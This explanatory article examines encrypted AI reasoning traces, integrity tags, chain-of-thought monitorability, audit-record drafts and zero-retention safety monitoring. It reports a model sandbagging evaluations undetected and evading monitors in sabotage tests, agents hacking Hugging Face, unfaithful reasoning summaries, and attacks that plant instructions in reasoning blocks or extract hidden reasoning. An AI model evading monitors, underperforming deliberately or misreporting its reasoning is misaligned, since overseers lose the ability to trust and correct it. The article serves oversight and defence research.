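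That result also shows the limits of hiding the trace. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the real reasoning, so they trained another model to reconstruct it from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and the reconstructions were good enough to help. Encryption makes copying harder, but a provider that still publishes summaries reveals part of what it wants to protect. Real traces would presumably help a rival more than reconstructions do, so encryption may still be quite valuable to the provider.

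The other arguments for secrecy don't require a provider to encrypt nearly everything. Anthropic encrypted only the dangerous parts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, although a filter that looks for such parts will sometimes miss something. OpenAI's concern was that it couldn't both train the trace to be presentable and rely on it for monitoring. Anthropic showed users a trace that hadn't had its usual character training, and warned them that it might seem impersonal or contain mistakes. That approach is harder to sustain if users or the press object to the trace, because the company then has a reason to train it.

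Encryption can't guarantee secrecy. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so someone may always find a way to make the model repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best and warn users never to rely on an encrypted block to keep information confidential.

One alternative is to delete the reasoning after each turn, which Alibaba's Qwen models offer as an option. This works for a chatbot that answers separate questions but less well for an agent, because a single turn can include dozens of tool calls and the model needs its reasoning until the last one finishes. Until then, either the provider stores the reasoning or the client still has to carry protected blocks. Deletion has drawbacks even where it is feasible, as users of Claude Code noticed when earlier reasoning went missing.

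Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Anthropic has already run such a mixed system. In October 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries. The policy would give researchers traces from commercial models and keep the provider's most valuable reasoning hidden. But a rival far behind could still learn from an older model, so the provider would have to judge how long to wait.

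Making older models' reasoning blocks readable could also make poisoned sessions easier to detect. In both demonstrations by Panfilov and colleagues, the planted instruction was in a block from an older or smaller model. If those blocks had been readable but still signed, a careful user or an automated scanner could have found the instruction before resuming the session.

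## What an intact trace tells someone overseeing the model

When a reasoning block passes a provider's check, the provider issued that block and nobody has changed it since. If the provider also binds each block to an account or to the earlier conversation, a pass means that the account or conversation is the same too. But people who oversee a model, whether they work for the provider, a customer or an outside auditor, mostly want to know why the model acted as it did. They can't learn that from a valid tag, because the server seals reasoning whether or not it is misleading.

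### What a valid tag leaves open

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must hold before anyone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning, and proposes what developers should disclose about each.

| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | It does the work in its internal activity instead | Raw traces and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
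| People can read the reasoning | The wording drifts into a private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning reflects the actual computation | The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Scores on several tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it |
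| Reading the reasoning adds to watching actions | The reasoning is too poor to help | The monitor's results with and without the reasoning |

A block could pass the provider's check in every one of these failures.

The provider's own monitor can read a new trace before the block leaves the server, so it doesn't need the tag to verify that the trace is genuine. Tamper evidence becomes useful to an overseer later, when the client sends the reasoning back or when somebody investigates a saved session.

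An intact trace is also useful only if someone monitors it. Davies and Bearman discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the site where people share models and data. OpenAI said afterwards that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system wasn't running at the time.

### Why genuine reasoning can be incomplete

Much of the current debate starts from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The paper argues that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile but imperfect, and that the opportunity to do so may not last.

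Their argument depends on how a transformer works, the design behind nearly all leading models. The computation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers in order. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one unless the model writes a token, which then goes in at the first layer. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through text the model writes. People can usually follow that text because the model learned to write from human language.

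This applies only to tasks too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may still write it out from habit, but training can change that. Korbak and colleagues also warn that even on a hard task, the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

The shopping agent from earlier needs many steps to compare forty suppliers, so the comparison will probably appear in its trace. Deciding not to ask for approval takes almost no steps, so an overseer might find a block with a valid tag that contains a careful price comparison but nothing about that decision, which mattered more.

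### What researchers and companies measured in 2026

Researchers measure faithfulness and monitorability separately. In the faithfulness test in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model receives the first model's answer and reasoning on one question, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered version of that question. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction.

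For monitorability, the researchers make a change that influences the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning has to detect the influence. The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of influenced cases flagged) × (share of other cases left unflagged)

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 80% of influenced cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

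GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's report on the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also says that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context.

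Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace. OpenAI scored this ability at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes a test in which just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

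Results at the other companies are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that, with the most effective prompt, Anthropic found slightly more of this control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length, but said that Argon was harder to monitor than past models. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so we can't tell from their results whose traces are the most trustworthy.

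A change in model design could weaken the argument from transformers. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra passes its computation through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more reasoning before writing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

Training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made traces more useful to monitors, including in models where monitorability had already degraded. The researchers don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. They consider missing information a particularly acute problem because neither clearer writing nor a better monitor can help if a trace adds nothing to what the prompt reveals.

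### Unreadable traces and a misleading summary

The traces Panfilov and colleagues recovered include examples of both illegible reasoning and a faulty summary. In one experiment, they asked GPT-5 to work through an obscure chemistry topic privately and to answer only "Ready". The recovered trace is mostly fragments, with repeated words and missing verbs, and is hard to follow in places. Its length matched the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI had reported, so the model that copied it out probably didn't drop much. The researchers had the impression that such text was more common in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini.

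OpenAI has had the same difficulty. Davies and Bearman note that when the company published reasoning from misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" next to the original text.

The faulty summary concerns a geometry problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. According to the summary that Anthropic's API returned, Claude Opus 4.8 applied the law of cosines, noticed that two triangles had right angles, and began to set up coordinates. The recovered trace instead opens with the model recognising a known competition problem and stating the correct answer, 60, before doing any working. Someone who read only the summary would think that the model had derived the answer.

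That summary was authentic because Anthropic's system produced it. The integrity check on Anthropic's server rejects summaries that a client has edited, whether or not the original was accurate.

Panfilov and colleagues report finding a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they didn't count them, so their examples show that these faults occur without showing how often. The recovered text may also differ from the original, which only the providers have.

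### Who can verify a block

Only the provider can check a block's tag, and the secret key it uses to do so also lets it seal new text. A valid tag therefore shows the provider that its customer hasn't altered the block, but the customer still has to trust that the provider is telling the truth.

Suppose the customer with the invoices finds that the agent has deleted her files from 2024. She has the encrypted reasoning on her computer and asks the provider what it contains. The provider replies that the model took her last message as permission. Neither she nor a court can check that reply against the encrypted reasoning.

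The provider could give its key to an independent expert. But if it uses one key for all its customers, as Green inferred for OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, the expert could read and forge every customer's blocks.

A public-key signature would put the customer in a stronger position, because she, her lawyer or a regulator could verify it without being able to produce one. The provider would also find it hard to deny issuing the block. However, a signature on encrypted text proves only that the provider issued something unreadable. Even if the text were readable, the signature would not prove that it was the model's real reasoning.

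Outside evaluators therefore depend on the companies for access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received internal models and their raw reasoning from several developers for a pilot risk assessment. Google has said it may share raw traces for specific purposes. Davies and Bearman want evaluators to work inside the companies, or an independent verification body to have similar access. An evaluator who can run the model and watch it reason needs a signature less than one who receives old transcripts.

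### Proposals for records that outsiders could check

Several draft internet standards would let outsiders verify records of what an AI agent did. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format with a digital signature over the whole record. The format has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and reasoning.

This format covers reasoning, but it can't make encrypted reasoning readable. A reasoning entry has a text field and an optional field for encrypted content, and the text field may be empty when the provider supplies only the encrypted version. An auditor could then confirm that the encrypted block matches the signed record without learning its contents.

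Who makes the record also matters. The format names the recording software separately from the agent, and that software may belong to the customer. A signature protects the record only after signing, so a customer could invent a tool result beforehand and the signature would still be valid. Birkholz and colleagues hope to address part of this with remote attestation, in which a machine supplies cryptographic evidence about the software it is running. That evidence could help show how the software recorded a conversation, but not whether the reasoning in it was faithful.

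*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adds an independent custodian. The company operating the agent signs each record, and the custodian runs a transparency service that keeps the records in an append-only log. Anyone who follows the log's rules can add an entry, but nobody can remove or replace one without detection. This would stop the company from secretly rewriting a record after an accident, but not from registering a false one. In another IETF draft, each signed receipt contains a hash of the one before.

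Both drafts describe records of an agent's actions. Actions are easier to log than reasoning because the operator can observe them without the provider's help.

Slides for a related IETF proposal describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal information while keeping the rest of the record. This would help companies that need to clean their logs, but only where they can read the reasoning. If the blocks are encrypted, they would not know which entry to remove.

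None of this was an established standard in 2026. When Birkholz and colleagues presented their format to the IETF, they said the IETF had no standard for verifiable agent records that worked across companies. Internet drafts expire within six months unless someone renews them, and the February version of their draft was due to expire on 29 August.

### What logging rules require

Birkholz and colleagues also compare rules that might apply to such records. The table is based on their summary and includes industry standards as well as laws.

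| Rule | What it requires of logs | Whether it mentions reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically; companies keep the logs for at least six months | Not in the passages quoted |
| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard | Nobody can alter the audit trail retroactively; companies keep it for 12 months | Guidance on AI asks for logs that allow an audit of the "reasoning process", where possible |
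| FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services | A chain of evidence that ensures integrity; 12 months of active storage and 18 of archive | Not in the passages quoted |
| ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard for AI security | Operators log system and user actions | Asks operators to monitor "internal states" |

Birkholz and colleagues write that all the frameworks require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. But the clauses they quote on this point come from the payment card standard, the American auditing standard SOC 2, FedRAMP and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, not from the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act clause covers vulnerability disclosures and lists of software components, so it has little to do with an agent's reasoning.

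The payment card guidance comes closest to requiring a usable record of reasoning, but its qualifier "where possible" leaves a large gap. A shop whose agent runs on a hosted model could store every encrypted block for a year and still be unable to audit any of them. The shop could reasonably say that a fuller record wasn't possible because its provider doesn't supply the readable trace.

### Failed checks as a warning

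A provider might still learn from a failed check that somebody is attacking. Panfilov and colleagues suggest watching for accounts that cause unusually many decryption errors, or that rapidly send the same block in unrelated sessions. The provider could then revoke the blocks involved. The researchers expect most users would hardly notice, although revoking a key that all customers share would be more disruptive.

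A single failure is very weak evidence of an attack because software faults often cause failures too. Clients drop fields, shorten histories and send requests to the wrong account, and in January 2026 a fault at Anthropic made genuine blocks fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 accounts out of 100,000 belong to attackers and that all 10 cause failures. If software faults cause failures in 2% of the other accounts, that adds about 2,000 accounts with failures. If every account with a failure set off an alarm, only about 1 alarm in 200 would identify an attacker.

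Counting failures would also have missed Panfilov and colleagues' July attacks, because the replayed blocks were valid and the servers accepted them. Looking for repeated blocks might have caught some of the attacks, but customers also repeat blocks when they branch a conversation. It would also miss an attacker who sends thousands of different blocks once each. Binding blocks to accounts makes failures more informative, because blocks from many strangers' accounts would all fail the account check.

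Customers can use some of these signals themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic list dropped blocks in their API responses. If a developer resumes a session and sees that the API dropped reasoning that came from another account, they have good reason to check where the session came from.

Providers can also notice suspicious work without counting failed checks. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green says that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped working partway through his experiments until he submitted pictures of his driving licence. He attributes this to the large number of experiments he had run.

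A failed check is evidence about the client, not the model, whatever caused the failure. A web page that steers the model's reasoning does not make the check fail.

### Monitoring when the provider keeps nothing

The provider can run a monitor while it handles each request, even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system, based on the one OpenAI uses internally, that monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools.

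The protected blocks can help such a monitor because each request to a stateless API includes the earlier reasoning. The server could decrypt it and review the conversation so far without having stored anything. The tags would show that the client hadn't rewritten the reasoning, though the client might have removed some of it.

A monitor that doesn't retain requests can't connect one conversation with another. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

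Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to this problem by introducing 30-day data retention for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy would be unpopular, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full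 alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

The scheme is for business and API customers. It doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

Zero retention also has exceptions. Under its current developer documentation, OpenAI may deny it to particular customers for particular models, after written notice. OpenAI may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that its staff don't normally review. It may instead let staff read content that its classifiers have flagged, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

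Private Safety Processing gives tamper evidence a new importance because the customer under suspicion may also be storing the evidence. OpenAI's August announcement mentions prompts and responses but not reasoning traces, and doesn't explain how the system would detect that a customer had altered or deleted stored content. A tag on each record would reveal an edit, but to detect that a whole conversation was missing, OpenAI would need to keep its own evidence that the conversation took place, such as a count or a hash.
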